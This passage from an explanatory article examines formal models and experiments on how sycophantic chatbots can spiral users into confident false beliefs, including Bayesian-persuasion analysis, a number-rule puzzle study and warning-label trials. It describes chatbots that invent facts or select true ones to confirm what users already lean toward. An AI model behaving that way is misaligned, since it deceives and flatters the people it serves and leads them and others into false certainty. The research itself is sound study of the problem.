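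One such fact raises Nadia's confidence from 50 to 60 percent, and six raise it to 92 percent. After twelve, her odds are about 130 to 1, or just over 99 percent. Only the difference between the number of facts for and against matters, so 20 in favour and 8 against would have the same effect as twelve in favour and none against.

Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. Nadia voices an opinion. If her belief in the closure stands at 60 percent, she voices that suspicion in 60 percent of such rounds and the opposite view in the rest.
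2. The chatbot samples two facts from the world, which she can't see.
3. It chooses one thing to report. In some rounds it picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing a fact if necessary. The share of rounds in which it does this is the sycophancy rate. In the other rounds, it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. Nadia updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot chose impartially.

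A confirmation makes Nadia surer of her suspicion, so she voices it more often, which gives the chatbot more chances to confirm it. Chandra and colleagues call the result catastrophic if the user reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds.

### How often the conversation goes wrong

The table gives the approximate share of trusting users who reach that point. These figures are calculated from the rules above rather than taken from the published charts, but they show the same pattern as the simulations. The middle column assumes each random invention is equally likely to favour either answer.

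| Share of rounds affected | Invents claims to please | Invents claims at random | Selects true facts to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 31% | 5% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 23% | 15% |

Even an impartial chatbot misleads a few users, because a run of unrepresentative facts can happen by chance. A sycophantic chatbot misleads far more, roughly 45 percent in Konigsberg's simulations when sycophancy is high.

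Random fabrications do less damage than sycophantic ones at the same rate because they err in both directions and tend to cancel out. Sycophantic fabrications tend to support whichever view the user already leans toward. If Nadia happens to become 60 percent confident in her suspicion, the next fabrication is more likely to support it than to oppose it.

Beliefs can also spiral towards the truth, since the chatbot supports whichever view the user voices. When it always agrees with the user and can freely make up facts, its replies contain no information about whether the office will close. Half of its users wrongly become certain that it will, and the other half become equally certain that it won't, with no better reason for their belief.

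### Why truthful replies are not enough

Many proposals for safer chatbots focus on stopping them from making things up. In the model, this cuts the rate of false certainty from 50 to 15 percent for a chatbot that always tries to please. But the chatbot can still mislead users by choosing which truths to mention.

The chance that neither of two facts supports the false suspicion is 3/5 × 3/5, or 36 percent. In the other 64 percent of cases, at least one supports it, and a truthful sycophant can report one that does. An impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact only 40 percent of the time. With five facts to choose from, the sycophant could confirm the suspicion 92 percent of the time, so giving a chatbot access to more sources may make the problem worse.

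At first the selection has no net effect. When Nadia speaks against the closure, the truthful sycophant reports a fact favouring it only 16 percent of the time. At a belief of 50 percent, the two cases average to 40 percent, the same as for an impartial chatbot. The bias appears only when her belief moves to one side. Once her belief passes about 71 percent, most of the facts she hears support the closure, although three in five of all the facts count against it.

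Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their best-known example, a prosecutor must report the results of an investigation truthfully but can choose how to investigate. A rational judge who knows this still convicts more defendants than are guilty. Nadia is in a worse position than the judge because she doesn't know that anyone is selecting the evidence. The argument isn't specific to software, and Chandra and colleagues note that it could also apply to a boss surrounded by yes-men.

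### A user who suspects flattery

One possible remedy is a warning. Suppose Nadia knew that the chatbot tried to please her in exactly half the rounds, making things up if necessary. When she voiced her suspicion, it would agree 80 percent of the time if she were right and 70 percent of the time if she were wrong. Each agreement would multiply her odds by only 8/7, or about 1.14, so she would need 35 in a row to become more than 99 percent certain. A contradiction would still divide her odds by 1.5, because the chatbot never contradicts her in the rounds when it is trying to please her.

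The informed user in the model doesn't know the sycophancy rate. She starts by considering every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, and learns about the chatbot and the disputed question at the same time. Chandra and colleagues found that catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when the true rate was between 10 and 50 percent. Spirals declined at rates of 60 percent and above because the chatbot agreed so constantly that the user could tell it was sycophantic. She then ignored most of what it told her and remained unsure about the question.

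For a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selected facts look more like honest reporting.

These increases are small in absolute terms because of a property of Bayes' rule. Suppose half of a group of informed users have a true suspicion and half have a false one. If their chatbots' sycophancy rates vary as the users assume, at least 99 of every 100 users who reach 99 percent certainty will be right. At most about 1 percent of the users with a false suspicion can therefore become that certain of it. The rate can be higher at a particular level of sycophancy, but not across all levels together.

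The trusting user has no such protection because she is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies. The model therefore shows that careful reasoning can lead to near certainty in a false belief when it starts from a mistaken assumption about the source, not that careful reasoning is useless against flattery. Chandra and colleagues add that even a small increase in how often this happens matters at scale, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

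Konigsberg argues that informed users still pass the harm on to other people. In 120,465 simulated trials, each user talked to a chatbot and then to a listener who assumed the user was an ordinary honest person. Ten rounds with someone who had used a fully sycophantic chatbot changed the listener's belief by about 10 percent. Informed users had 85 to 95 percent as much effect on the listener as trusting users did, although they were almost never deluded themselves.

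That comparison makes the harm sound worse than it is. Konigsberg measures the gap between what the listener believes and what the listener would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who has learned nothing also creates a gap, because she has nothing useful to pass on. Her listener ends up less well informed, but not necessarily deluded. Konigsberg suggests that listeners push back against confident nonsense but accept bias that sounds moderate. That may be true of people, but the model doesn't test it, because its listener never pushes back against anything.

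### What the model leaves out

The user starts at 50 percent, which suits a question like Nadia's better than the beliefs in the clinical cases. Few people would initially think there was a 50 percent chance that they had broken the world's encryption. Someone who started at one in a million would need 46 net confirmations to reach 99 percent, and would almost never mention the idea to begin with. Real conversations can still lead to such a belief through a series of vaguer claims that each sound plausible after the last, but the model doesn't allow for this.

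The user in this model also cannot consult friends, books or a search engine. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) includes outside evidence in an alternative model, where belief changes continuously rather than in rounds. The strength of the feedback is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, so there is no feedback if either is zero. If the user has no initial bias, their belief returns to 50 percent when the feedback is weak. When the feedback exceeds a threshold, the belief settles above or below 50 percent, and only strong outside evidence can bring it back.

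Ghosh and colleagues describe the result as a trap of unshakeable conviction, but in their equation, belief is less extreme when feedback is near the threshold. It settles at about 90 percent when feedback is twice the threshold, and reaches 99 percent only when feedback is nearly 11 times the threshold. Their point about outside evidence does fit the case of Allan Brooks, who gave up his theory after a second chatbot judged it almost certainly false. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, one fact that is about 130 times more likely if the belief is false than if it is true would cancel twelve confirmations.

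The model also simplifies by keeping the sycophancy rate constant. In logs of real delusional conversations, Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's earlier endorsements made further ones more likely. Sycophancy that increases during a conversation could be harder to detect, because the user would have learned to trust the chatbot while it was still fairly honest. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gallacher and colleagues have extended the model with a coupled feedback loop for the chatbot's sycophancy.

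Because the ideal reasoner has no emotions, real people may be easier or harder to mislead than she is. Chandra and colleagues treat her as an upper limit on how well people could resist, so that if she can be misled, anyone can. But she takes every reply fully into account, which people don't, so someone who is stubborn, bored or half reading may be safer than she is. A lonely person may be less safe if they want a reply to be true, or keep talking to a chatbot because it is kind.

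### A test with number puzzles

Nobody has tested the model's central prediction, that some people would reach 99 percent confidence in a falsehood over 100 rounds, but a short, harmless test supported a related prediction.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths consider a user who tells a chatbot which of many possible explanations seems best. The chatbot then offers examples that would be typical if that explanation were true. These examples can't help the user choose a better explanation, because they depend on the choice already made. If a tenth of users start with the right explanation, a tenth will still have it later, but each user will be more certain of the one they have.

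The researchers tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they guessed a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" would take 8, 10, 12 as confirmation, but 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess was wrong.

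| How GPT-5.1 chose the sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to praise the user | 11.8% | not given here |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The confirming chatbot used only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so the result is good evidence that selectively chosen true examples can mislead real people. The ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which sequences to choose, did about as badly. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since the chatbot told to make people feel clever did no worse than the ordinary one.

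The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Most people failed even with random sequences, and confidence rose by only a few points with the ordinary chatbot, which is far from delusion. More people left the random group before giving a final rating (16 percent, compared with 2 percent in the confirming group), so the large fall in confidence is less certain than the difference in discovery.

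### Do people allow for flattery?

The danger in the model depends on whether users take agreement at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann think most people don't. In their own model, advice brings two users with opposite leanings closer together unless the chatbot's sycophancy exceeds what they expect by more than half the initial distance between them.

Their experiment allows a rough estimate of how close people came to that limit. Assuming participants judged the ordinary chatbot correctly, the extra-sycophantic one exceeded their expectations by about 0.44 standard deviations, not far below the 0.51 at which their choices would have started to diverge. The conversations were also short, with about nine messages in total. Nadia needs at least twelve replies to reach 99 percent, so the experiment is weak evidence about conversations that go on for weeks.

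The share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted people's choices better than how flattering the chatbot was. We would expect this if information matters more than feelings, so it does support one of the simplifications made by Chandra and colleagues.

Personal quarrels may be different. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a control group saw none. The first group's banner stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second group's added that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

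The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people a little less inclined to use it again. But people who saw them felt only slightly less in the right than people who saw no label, by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and they were no more willing to make amends.

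This is weaker evidence against labels than the title suggests. The researchers decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For how much users felt they were in the right, the margins of error for the two stronger labels included benefits of up to 0.19 and 0.20. A benefit that large would be about a third of the difference Cheng and colleagues found between affirming and disapproving chatbots. Labels might therefore help somewhat, though probably much less than awareness helps the user in the model.

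Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, and the labels did not reduce that feeling. If they are right, a model without emotions leaves out something important, and so does Ghosh and colleagues' assumption that an informed user has almost no liking for flattery. People may also believe that a warning applies only to others. Or many participants may have already known about sycophancy and so learned little from the banner.

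More specific warnings may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that disclosed a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal with the interface, compared with 15.3 points without it. That chatbot was steering users towards a goal rather than agreeing with them. The same approach may work less well against flattery, because people have less reason to welcome a warning about someone who tells them they are right.
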